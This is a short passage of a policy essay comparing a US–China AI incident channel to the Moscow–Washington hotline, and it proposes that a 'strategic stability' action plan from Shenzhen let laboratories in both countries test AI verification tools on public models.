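As Chinese television suggested, the present channel resembles the Moscow–Washington hotline. It is less like the 1988 experiment. The hotline opened in August 1963, 25 years before the joint explosions, and was useful without any agreement on how to measure the yield of a nuclear explosion. An AI incident channel could likewise prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without ever leading to verification.

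In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan is the one official opening for something more. A single line in it allowing laboratories in both countries to test verification tools on public models would be a small commitment, and it would give cautious universities the permission they need.
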